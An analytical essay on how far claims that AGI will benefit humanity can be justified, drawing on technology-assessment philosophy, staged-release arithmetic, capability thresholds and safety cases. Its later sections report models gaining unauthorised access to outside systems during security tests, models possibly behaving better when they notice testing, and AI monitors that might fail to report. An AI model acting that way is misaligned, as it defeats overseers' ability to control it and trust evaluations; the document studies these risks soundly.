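If assessors do not predict, they need some other way to show that their statements are better than guesses. In *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment*, Grunwald first separates consequences that follow from a machine's design wherever anyone uses it from those that depend on circumstances, including people's choices. Engineers can check the first kind in a laboratory, but parliaments mostly want to know about the second.

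Engineers can predict little about a trained AI model, even from its design. They can calculate how much computation an answer will take, but they can learn whether the model is able to find flaws in software only by testing the finished model.

Nobody can check today whether a statement about a technology's future social effects is true, and Grunwald thinks nobody can reliably say how reliable it is either. Calling a forecast 80% reliable is itself a forecast, which would need its own estimate of reliability, and so on without end. Waiting would show whether some statements are true, but the decision has to come first. Others can't be checked even afterwards. If a government bans a technology, nobody finds out what it would have done, and people who act on a forecast may make it come true or prevent it from doing so.

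Grunwald also does not expect social science to discover laws that would fill the gap. A researcher can establish that one state of affairs always leads to another only by recreating the starting conditions and getting the same result. But a society never returns to its starting conditions, because people learn from what happened the first time.

Grunwald therefore judges forecasts by their justification rather than their truth. A fortune-teller may turn out to be right, but listeners can only believe the prophecy or not. An assessor gives reasons for a forecast, which people with different politics can examine, rejecting the bad ones. Grunwald presumes that good reasons usually make forecasts more accurate, but he does not say that they guarantee accuracy.

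His regress argument proves less than he wants it to. The low success rate that Fye and colleagues found for long-range technology forecasts is a rough guide to how much to trust the next one. Using it requires assuming that the next case will resemble the earlier ones, but weather forecasters make the same assumption every day, and their percentages are still useful. The argument is stronger when there are few comparable forecasts to count, as is roughly the case with AGI.

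### One sentence about AGI, taken apart

Judging a forecast by its reasons requires identifying them first. Grunwald studies what he calls technology futures, which are present descriptions of a possible future with a technology. He lists their components, which range from established knowledge, through values and several sorts of assumption, to pure speculation.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a typical promise in February 2023. He wrote that AGI, if successfully created, "could help us elevate humanity" by increasing abundance, speeding up the world economy and helping to discover knowledge that "changes the limits of possibility". Under Grunwald's list, the sentence divides roughly as follows.

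| Ingredient | What the promise relies on |
|---|---|
| Established knowledge | AI helps with some research. It could predict the structures of proteins by 2023 and has since settled open problems in mathematics |
| Estimates that present knowledge supports | Larger models will be more capable, because their loss falls predictably with computing power |
| Values | Abundance and growth improve people's lives, and the gain to humanity as a whole is what counts |
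| Other things staying as they are | Markets, governments and laboratories go on turning discoveries into things people can use |
| Suppositions without evidence | Developers create AGI "successfully", which seems to include controlling it, and its owners share the gains |
| Speculation | AGI will change what is possible at all |

Another reader might sort some of these differently, but sorting them shows where the argument is weak. The established knowledge is solid, but it concerns research, not who would receive the abundance. The argument depends mostly on the word "successfully". Few people would call it a success if developers built an AGI they could not control, so the promise is close to a claim that AGI will be good if it turns out well. Altman did warn of misuse and drastic accidents in the same post. Predictions of disaster can be broken down in the same way, since they usually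 include a supposition about what goals the system will have.

The values need as much attention as the facts, because someone who puts equality above growth could accept every factual claim and still reject the conclusion. *Technology Futures*, by the German engineering academy acatech, argues that no technology future is objective and calls for authors to disclose the values, agendas and interests behind theirs. An AI company would therefore disclose that it gains investment and customers when people believe its predictions of benefit. That interest is a reason to check the company's argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

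The procedure does not produce a probability, and two people can agree on every row of the table but still disagree about whether anyone should build AGI.

### Predictions, scenarios and interpretation

Grunwald argues that a government's use of forecasts should depend on how far they agree. When serious forecasts converge, the government can plan around them, as it does when it trains teachers for children who have already been born. When they differ within limits, it should draw up several scenarios and look for robust policies, which work acceptably in all of them. For example, projections of world energy demand in 2050 have differed by a factor of two to four, but energy researchers could still agree on which extremes to leave out.

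Sometimes people cannot agree even on the limits of what might happen, as in the early debate on nanotechnology, when predictions ran from paradise to apocalypse and nobody had a way to rank them. Grunwald thinks we can learn almost nothing about the future from such predictions, but he recommends studying them to learn about the hopes, fears and interests of the people who make them.

Governments now mostly use scenarios to consider the future of AI. The British Government Office for Science developed a set in 2023 and published a new one, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the five futures, which cover the next four years. In one, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected, and in another, progress accelerates sharply. Mehnert, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) wrote three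 scenarios for European research policy. The think tank CFG uses five for Europe: a plateau in AI progress, a sharp acceleration, a market dominated by a few large firms, a US-China arms race, and international cooperation. It identified twenty policies that it judges would perform well in all five.

A policy that works in five scenarios may fail in a sixth, and the people who write the scenarios choose which five to include. The method also suits some decisions better than others. Training regulators to test AI systems is useful whether progress stalls or speeds up. Building AGI cannot be robust in this sense, because informed people take seriously both futures in which it brings enormous benefits and futures in which it kills everyone. Scenarios can help a ministry plan for 2030, but they do much less to support a promise of benefit to all of humanity over many decades. Only Grunwald's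 interpretive approach remains for a promise of that kind.

### Studying the vision instead of the technology

Vision assessment puts that approach into practice. Lösch, Böhle and colleagues (2019), in *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, treat a vision as a fact about the present. They want assessors to find out who produced it, who uses it and for what, which decisions it affects, and which alternatives it displaces. Assessors should also compare rival visions to find the assumptions they share, which are easy to miss. Rival transport plans, for example, may all assume that most people will travel by car.

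A vision of a technology can have large effects even if the technology never does what its supporters promised. Grunwald gives the example of the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in West Germany. About seven billion marks were spent on it because such reactors offered the prospect of almost limitless energy. Public support for nuclear power collapsed during construction, particularly after the Chernobyl disaster, and the finished plant never produced electricity.

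Forecasts can also do good by prompting people to prevent what they predict. In 1962, Rachel Carson warned in *Silent Spring* of a world in which pesticides had killed the birds. Governments restricted DDT, and the birds survived. Her forecast did not come true, which is a good reason not to judge warnings by accuracy alone.

Hermeneutic assessment, which takes its name from the theory of interpretation, looks more closely at what a vision means to people. Grunwald leaves the choice of methods open, and Mehnert's *The Futures Circle* finds that the resulting research is often erratic. It proposes three steps in a fixed order, taken from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur. The analyst first looks for the shared ideas that a vision draws on, then at how its creators put it together, and finally at how audiences take it up. Visions of human enhancement, for instance, draw on the shared idea that people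 are machines that engineers can upgrade.

Altman's promise draws on the idea that humanity's main problem is scarcity of goods and knowledge. Scarcity causes a great deal of misery, but most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and abundance would not obviously fix that.

Interpretation can reveal a premise like this one, which the people who wrote the vision may not know they hold. A parliament cannot learn from it whether the promised cures will arrive. Interpreters also have much freedom in deciding what a vision expresses, and two of them may disagree with no test to settle the matter. Grunwald claims only that the work makes democratic debate more transparent.

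Assessors also choose whose visions to interpret. In *On “not having a future”*, the philosopher Sand (2019) argues that they have concentrated on the visions of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the northern hemisphere. Sand recounts a 1977 event at a Los Angeles museum, where about a thousand enthusiasts heard the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plans for space colonies while laid-off workers outside held signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". The workers also had a future in mind, but O'Neill had founded an institute to promote his. Assessors who study only the well-promoted visions, even critically, give them more attention. Promises about AGI come mostly from a few companies in rich countries, so an assessor who starts from them will hear little from most of the people the promises concern.

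### When the "if" drops out

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks ethicists have been far too willing to discuss such visions. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a pattern he found throughout the debate on nanotechnology. Someone says that if a certain technology becomes possible, it will raise an urgent question. Everyone then forgets the "if" and discusses the question as though the technology were on its way.

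Nordmann's clearest example is ageing. If doctors could stop people from ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to killing them. Campaigners conclude from this that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in the deaths. This assumes that the research would succeed within some relevant period, and nobody has shown that. Nordmann is just as sceptical of graphs that apply the past growth in the power of computer chips to technology as a whole and extend it into the future.

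Arguments for AGI can go wrong in the same way. Bostrom's case for taking a large risk holds only if a successful superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives. A reader who drops the "if" will conclude that every day of delay is already causing deaths. People can drop the "if" from warnings about AGI too, and Nordmann criticises the opponents of technological visions along with the supporters. He worries most that people have limited attention for ethics, and that giving it to immortality leaves less for the technologies already changing their lives.

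*Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) reviews the replies to Nordmann, including the argument that an unlikely event can deserve thought when a great deal depends on it. This expected-value reasoning treats the event as uncertain and assigns it a probability, whereas the people Nordmann criticises in effect treat it as certain. However, someone has to estimate that probability, and under deep uncertainty people who want a high figure and people who want a low one can both find support.

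Nordmann's 2007 examples of premature debates included whether criminal law should hold machines responsible as they come to act more independently. That example has dated. In September 2025 GAO briefed Congress on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and listed open questions about them, such as whether they will put people out of work. Lawyers who had started on the question early would have had some useful distinctions ready, although they would have known very little about the systems.

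Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, later argued that people can prepare for surprises without knowing the future. He recalls an experiment in which physics students ran across a court and tried to drop a ball so that it landed on a mark. Many let go too late even though they knew the law of inertia, which basketball players don't need to hit the mark. Trying hard to foresee the future can even make people less prepared. Energy experts watching the latest science, for example, missed the rise of fracking, which was an old idea.

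Nordmann would treat an imagined world as a proposal and ask whether we would like to live in it, without asking whether it will come about. People who know nothing about computing could then join a discussion of AGI, because they can judge whether they want the life it is supposed to bring. His advice on preparation is harder to apply to AGI. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power station because similar accidents have happened before, but nothing like AGI has happened before.

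### Arguments from what could happen

Altman's promise contains a "could" as well as an "if". Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines arguments that rely on nothing more than a "can" or a "could", which the Swedish philosopher calls mere possibility arguments. The hopeful version goes like this:

1. A can lead to B.
2. We should bring B about.
3. Therefore we should do A.

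The fearful version concludes that we should avoid A because it can lead to something bad. Such arguments are sometimes good enough. If a visitor to an arms factory is about to put a new pistol to his head and pull the trigger for fun, "it could be loaded" is a sufficient reason to stop, because he loses nothing by stopping. But in most decisions there is something to lose on both sides. Possibilities are also easy to invent, since almost any action could start a chain of events that ends in a war.

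Hansson proposes a *test of alternative effects* to reject bad arguments. When an argument relies on the possibility that an action will have some effect, one looks for an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and at least as important. AGI could cure diseases, for example, but the same skill in biology could help someone create a new one. Unless there is some reason to think the cures are more plausible or more important, their mere possibility is no argument for building AGI. This doesn't mean we should refrain from building it, because, as Hansson notes, an equally urgent counterargument only cancels the original one.

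The *test of alternative causes* is whether an equally good result is just as plausible without the technology. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology used to promise cheap desalination. Nobody knew whether nanotechnology, biotechnology or something else would provide it, so the promise supported research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular. The same objection applies to a promise that AGI will cure diseases, until someone shows that AGI is more likely to do so than specialised AI and ordinary medical research.

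The tests also screen out weak fears. Critics said nanotechnology would widen the gap between those who had it and those who did not. Hansson replies that any useful new technology can do this, including whatever a government would fund instead.

Both tests require judging whether two possibilities are about equally plausible, and people disagree about that for AGI. Optimists say developers can block requests for dangerous biology while allowing medical ones, and pessimists doubt the blocks will hold. How long an effect lasts matters too. Hansson suggests taking a possibility more seriously if it is new in kind, if it has no limits in space or time, or if it would disturb a complex system that is in balance. Human extinction has no limit in time, whereas a cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone who is ill by then, though not those who died waiting.

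People can use evidence to show that an outcome is more than merely possible. The finding that about half of smokers die early because of smoking is harder to dismiss than the statement that cigarettes can kill, since many things can. A developer defending a promise of cures could likewise report how often drugs that AI helped to find have succeeded in clinical trials, compared with other drugs. That would be evidence about present AI, and applying it to AGI would take a further argument, but it would support the promise better than saying only that AGI could produce cures.

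### How much anyone can know, and when

Sand, who criticised assessors for their choice of visions, also thinks that many of them have become too sceptical about what can be known of the future. He accepts that nobody can check a statement about 2050 by observing 2050. But nobody can observe the past either, and historians and geologists know a lot about it by reasoning from what they can observe now. In his view, people can reason about the future in the same way and gain modest knowledge of it. He adds that the sceptics do this themselves when they call the future "open", since that is a claim about the future based on evidence from the present.

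The comparison with history makes the future seem a little more knowable than it is, because we have fossils and documents from the past and nothing from the future. But many causes of future events already exist. For example, everyone who will be thirty in 2050 has already been born. AI developers can forecast a larger model's test scores much better than its uses or effects. Sand is therefore right that scepticism about the whole future goes too far, but Grunwald's doubts still apply to social effects, and every claim of benefit depends on predicting those.

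If knowledge grows as a technology develops, the method of assessment can change with it. Engineers already rate a technology's progress on nine technology readiness levels, from basic principles to a working system in regular use. De Jong proposes a matching scale of *ethics readiness*. At the low levels, where little is certain, assessors should study how people give a technology meaning, including who promotes which vision and who will have to live with the results. At the higher levels, they can study consequences. De Jong applies the idea to quantum technology and warns against counting on flexible design to fix everything later. A large quantum computer could break much of today's encryption whatever adjustable features its designers included.

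The scale is hard to apply to AI because a general-purpose model has no single level of maturity. Programmers have used AI tools long enough for researchers to measure the effects on their output, but a model that helps programmers may be untried as a manager or a negotiator. Assessors would have to rate each use separately and rate it again when a new model came out. AGI would sit near the bottom of the scale, where de Jong recommends studying visions. But some of the feared outcomes would be irreversible, and it would be too late to start studying those once the consequences were clear. De Jong accepts that even unlikely outcomes may deserve early attention when their effects would be vast. That exception covers much of what people most want to know about AGI, so assessors would have to study its possible consequences while the evidence is still poor.

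## Releasing in steps and setting conditions

AI developers often promise to release a new system gradually, watch what happens, and stop if it goes badly. They rarely claim that they can foresee everything it will do. Their argument that the technology will do more good than harm therefore depends on people finding mistakes and correcting them in time. It doesn't require anyone to list the system's capabilities beforehand.

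### Decisions that people can take back

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge advised people who cannot foresee a technology's effects to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasts would solve his control dilemma. He called a decision corrigible if people would discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and could correct it before it did much harm. He also favoured systems that stay controllable after they have spread, choices that keep other options open, and plans with tolerable results even if the forecasts behind them are wrong.

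Suppose a power company expects demand for electricity to grow. It can build one large nuclear station or a series of small gas turbines. If demand stays flat, the company can stop after the second turbine, but it may spend ten years building the nuclear station before it learns that nobody needs the power. The turbines may produce more expensive electricity, but Collingridge thinks the extra cost can be worth paying.

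He later named some signs that a technology will be hard to correct, such as large units, long building times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. By these signs, a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers is easy to correct. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to ChatGPT three days after releasing it, because it flattered users excessively. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot withdraw it, since anyone may have kept a copy. The data centres behind both kinds of model cost billions of dollars, which their owners want to recover, so the industry's growth is much harder to reverse than a single release.

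### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why someone facing an irreversible choice may do well to wait, even if they do not mind taking risks. They were writing about the development of wild land. Suppose a dam is worth 20 if a planner builds it this year and 18 if they build it next year. Leaving the valley alone is worth either 0 or 36, with equal odds, and the planner will learn which from a survey that ends next year.

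Building now is worth 20 and never building is worth 18 on average, so a planner who compares only these two options will build. But waiting is worth 27, because half the time the planner will build next year and gain 18, and half the time the planner will keep a valley worth 36. Without the survey, waiting would be worth only 18. Arrow and Fisher called the 9 that the survey adds quasi-option value. In the same year, Claude Henry, a French economist, showed that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. In the example, such a planner would value the valley at 18 and flood it by building now.

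This reasoning supports delay only if the delay produces something useful. Research on existing models may do that, but waiting reveals little about social effects that appear only when the technology is in use. Delay can also be irreversible, as it is for people who die before the launch in Bostrom's models.

### The arithmetic of a trial

A limited release is a way to learn from use without taking the whole risk. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a loss of 200. Launching it at once is worth

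0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

Now suppose a trial costs 10 and catches half of the bad cases before they do harm. The developer stops if the trial shows a problem and launches otherwise, so the plan is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 200 − 10 = +10

The ability to stop has changed the expected value of releasing the same technology from negative to positive. If the trial catches a share d of the bad cases, the plan is worth 50 − 80 × (1 − d), which breaks even when d is 37.5%. If d is between 12.5% and 37.5%, the trial is better than launching at once but worse than doing nothing.

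The required share rises quickly with the size of the possible loss.

| Loss in the bad case (chance 40%) | Share of bad cases the trial must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 200 | 37.5% |
| 400 | 68.8% |
| 2,000 | 93.8% |
| 20,000 | 99.4% |

The trial needs to catch a smaller share of the bad cases when the disaster is very unlikely to begin with. If the loss of 20,000 has a 1% chance, that share is about 56%.

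Trials also stop some good cases by mistake. If the trial in the original example stops a share f of them, the plan is worth 10 − 60f, which is negative once f exceeds one in six. The value of adding a second trial of the same quality depends on whether it catches what the first one missed. If it catches half of those cases, the plan is worth 22. If it misses the same cases as the first, the plan is worth only 2. Releasing a system in many steps therefore gives good protection only when each step can reveal problems that the earlier steps missed.

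The example assumes that someone knows how many bad cases a trial will catch. For a new medicine, past trials give a rough idea of that number, but AGI has no such record.

### Steps, thresholds and safety cases

OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 was an early staged release. OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce false or abusive text. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and published the largest. Two students had already released a copy of about the same size in August, so OpenAI did not fully control when people could use a model that large.

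OpenAI now calls its approach iterative deployment and has listed it among the foundations of its safety framework (OpenAI, 2025). Sam Altman had argued in 2023 that gradual release lets society adapt while the developer learns from experience. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) think that a developer may overlook one of its model's capabilities but that the model's users together are likely to find it.

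For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend "observe and mitigate". The developer widens access in stages, watches for problems through monitoring, incident reports and rewards for people who find faults, and then adds stricter rules for the problems that occur. One of their reasons is that early rules can do more harm than good. They cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic gains without making flying less safe.

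Shah and colleagues also say the policy is insufficient for harms that could damage humanity as a whole, because waiting for one to happen before responding would be too dangerous. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Precautions against such harms have to be based on limited evidence, so some will prove useless or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, and respond by preparing for dangers that foreseeable improvements could bring and leaving more speculative ones for later.

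One way to prepare is to set capability thresholds: a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and states what it will do if a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two levels. OpenAI would not release a model that reached the High level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reached the Critical level, the company would also need safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. A group of OpenAI's leaders advised on the safeguards, and senior management could accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features that developers' policies share, commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections are ready.

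Thresholds suit an open-ended technology better than a forecast does, because a developer who uses them does not have to predict when a model will become dangerous. But a developer can only write a threshold for a danger that someone has already thought of. A model could stay below every threshold and still do a kind of damage that nobody anticipated.

A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and engineers use it in aviation and nuclear power. The developer has to show this, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning training runs. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational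 north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### "Provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken"

Google DeepMind has stated the conditional claim more openly than most. Shah and colleagues write that AGI has "tremendous benefits that outweigh these risks, provided appropriate precautionary measures are taken". Because of that condition, the claim gives nobody a reason to build AGI without the precautions. The claim about benefits and the condition about precautions each need their own support.

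Shah and colleagues cite very large estimates of the benefits. If AGI raised living standards everywhere to a level that rich countries consider respectable, world income would rise about tenfold, a gain worth roughly $13,500 trillion today. If every child in the world learned basic skills, the extra income over the rest of this century would come to about $732 trillion. These figures estimate the value of reaching the goals, but not how likely AGI is to reach them or how much of the progress people would make without it. Shah and colleagues also add the condition that AGI be "deployed safely, widely and cost-effectively", and it would be hard to argue against a technology that met that condition.

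Existing systems also provide evidence. In one large experiment, practising with GPT-4's help improved people's performance on school mathematics problems, and another AI system predicted 380,000 stable new materials. These results make the general promise more believable, but the second came from a specialised system, so it fails Hansson's test of alternative causes as an argument for AGI.

Shah and colleagues call their plan for the precautions a research agenda with many open problems. The plan deals with people who deliberately misuse AI and with systems that knowingly act against their developers' intentions. They set aside what they call structural risks, in which many people, companies and AI systems interact harmfully although none is individually at fault. They also leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work, and regard government and industry rules as at least as important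 as the technical measures they describe. So even if the plan worked completely, the condition in their sentence might still not hold.

They describe four arguments a developer could use in a safety case against a misaligned system, and acknowledge the weakness of each.

| Argument | Why the system would do no severe harm | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not do so even if it tried | May soon stop applying, as models improve |
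| Supervision | Monitors would notice and people would step in | An AI monitor might itself be misaligned and fail to report |
| Incentives | Training gave it the intended goals | It is unclear how to show that training covered enough situations |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that it produces only safe outputs | Researchers are still far from being able to do this |

Only the first two arguments are much use today. The third depends on whether anyone can test a system's goals, which is a separate problem.

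### Small enough steps

The approach relies on each step being small. Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump far ahead when computing power, data and research effort rise gradually. They can tolerate surprises that are rare, modest and confined to one skill. If a model went in one step from a chatbot to a system that could do every job in the economy, they expect developers would have missed some major problem.

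The evidence for this is fairly good. Shah and colleagues cite research that used experiments with a twentieth of the computing power to predict a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. They also searched the literature on sudden improvements and found only a few cases in which accuracy on a task rose from chance to more than 90% between one model and the next. In their two examples, the later model used roughly ten times as much computing power as the earlier one.

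But the assumption ties progress to inputs such as research effort, rather than to dates. If AI systems take over AI research, that effort could grow very quickly, and a capability that arrived right on trend could still arrive within weeks. Shah and colleagues accept this and expect to need AI's help with safety work to keep up. Another gap they mention is that someone outside the laboratory may discover a better way to get results from a model already in use, suddenly giving its users capabilities that no safety test had covered. The developer could then restrict access only if it ran the model on its own computers.

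### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026 OpenAI had to act on conditions it had set for itself. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face, and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that it had also moved resources to safety work.

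After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described the arrangements that followed. Training now takes place without a live internet connection. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must also pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release.

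These pauses are evidence for the conditional claim, because a company under heavy commercial pressure stopped expensive work twice in two months. But both times it acted after something had gone wrong, and halting within 35 seconds helps only once a person or a monitor has noticed a problem. It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept to its own threshold. It was already rewriting the framework when it announced the August pause, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. The old framework allowed a release if OpenAI's own leaders judged the safeguards good enough.

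A mistake can go unnoticed for months, as happened at Anthropic. The company disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems on three occasions during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed some relevant records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and faults in the models' behaviour, and describes changes to address both.

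Four cases found in 481 million records suggest that such events are rare. But one of them took seven months to find, and Collingridge's first requirement was that people discover mistakes quickly. The incidents also undermine the assumption in the arithmetic above that the trial is harmless. Testers ran Anthropic's models without their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the tests themselves affected outsiders.

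### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to safety cases that an AI developer has produced. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating for misalignment to "low". One of the eight claims in its argument about misalignment is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour without the company's knowledge is "very unlikely". Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so the argument depends heavily on the first judgement.

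Four lines of evidence support that judgement, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones. Anthropic says two of them make the misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. One possible shared fault is that models may notice when people are testing them and behave better. METR (2026) warned in March that this could weaken the test results in an earlier Anthropic report, and the August report lists it among its own limitations.

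In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

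METR accepted what Shah and colleagues call an inability argument, and little else. The review therefore supports the models Anthropic had in July but gives almost no support to more capable ones.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI would speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that this section of an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is awkward for a policy built on thresholds, because two informed groups examined the same models and could not be sure whether they had crossed one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the newsletter ai.rud.is, reported that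 the company's best tests of research tasks had reached their ceiling, as Cybench had in security. It also pointed out a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic had not noticed for eleven months.

Anthropic had some control over METR's reviews, which bears on how far readers can trust them. For the October review, METR's staff relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. In November METR saw much more, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties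 to the companies it reviews and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right that METR has no power to stop Anthropic, but its reviews are still useful as evidence, because it has published findings that embarrass the company.

### A commitment to pause, and its withdrawal

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 of the policy dropped that unilateral commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

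*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change. Amodei says the company needs the flexibility, and that its strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which it shows that developers can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He argues that this works far better if the company is among the leaders. He lists things Anthropic did for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting state regulation and putting strong biological safeguards on its models. Mowshowitz, often a critic, agrees that such steps were expensive.

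The defence may well be reasonable as strategy, but it changes the benefit claim. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps a promise to stop if the evidence is bad. That becomes much harder if the company promises only to use its judgement and counts staying ahead as part of what makes it useful, because it could then treat a bad result as a reason either to stop or to keep leading. A commitment also matters most when it is hard to keep, and people who relied on this one have now seen the company drop it.

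### When rivals do not stop

The motive behind the change matters because a developer that stops alone may achieve little. In the worked example, suppose the trial catches a bad case and the developer gives up, but there is a chance r that a rival launches an equally harmful system anyway. The plan is then worth 10 − 40r to the world as a whole. If r exceeds one in four, the world would have been better off if nobody had pursued the technology, even though the trial worked just as well. The plan is still better than launching at once unless r exceeds three in four, so fear of competition is often a poor reason to skip the trial.

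Shah and colleagues similarly argue that if one developer blocks dangerous requests and another does not, an attacker will use the second developer's system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest overall grade to Anthropic and failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. DeepSeek and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models, so they cannot withdraw those models.

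Developers mostly respond by asking for rules that bind everyone. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and compatible standards abroad. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival laboratories would take together, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought they might struggle to agree. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where that threshold should lie and how a developer would pass it (ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

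Shared rules would lower r and address competition better than any one company's promise can, but someone would have to enforce them. Until such rules exist, the argument that people will correct mistakes in time has to hold for the least careful developer able to build the system, and the most careful developer's safeguards cannot establish that it does.

### Low risk and benefit

Even a perfect safety case would show only that a system was unlikely to do severe harm. A useless system can meet that standard, so a claim of benefit needs separate evidence that the system is useful. How much risk is acceptable also depends on how large the benefit is.

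Shah and colleagues reply that safety is easy if nothing else matters, since a developer can simply not build AGI. They therefore look for measures that block misuse without hindering useful work. This sensible aim guards against excessive caution, but they take the benefits for granted. Anthropic's August report has a separate part on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. But a company can do good by taking the place of a less careful rival even if everyone would be better off without either company.

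AI developers could treat each stage of a release like a drug trial and look for benefits as well as harms. Researchers registered the experiment with GPT-4 and school mathematics in advance, which committed them to a question before they saw the results. A developer could likewise register the benefits it expects from its next model and make wider release depend on the result. OpenAI's High and Critical levels, by contrast, apply only to dangers.

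## Relying on the system's goals instead of its capabilities

One argument that Shah and colleagues suggest for a safety case is that training gave the system the goals its developers intended. A developer who could show this would have a reason to expect benefit as well as safety, because a capable system with good goals should produce good results, even by means nobody foresaw. The developer would not have to list the system's capabilities beforehand.

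### Predicting the result without the moves

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained this reasoning in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak chess player cannot predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and in any given position would guess the same move for him as for an ordinary grandmaster. But the weak player can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict each turn.

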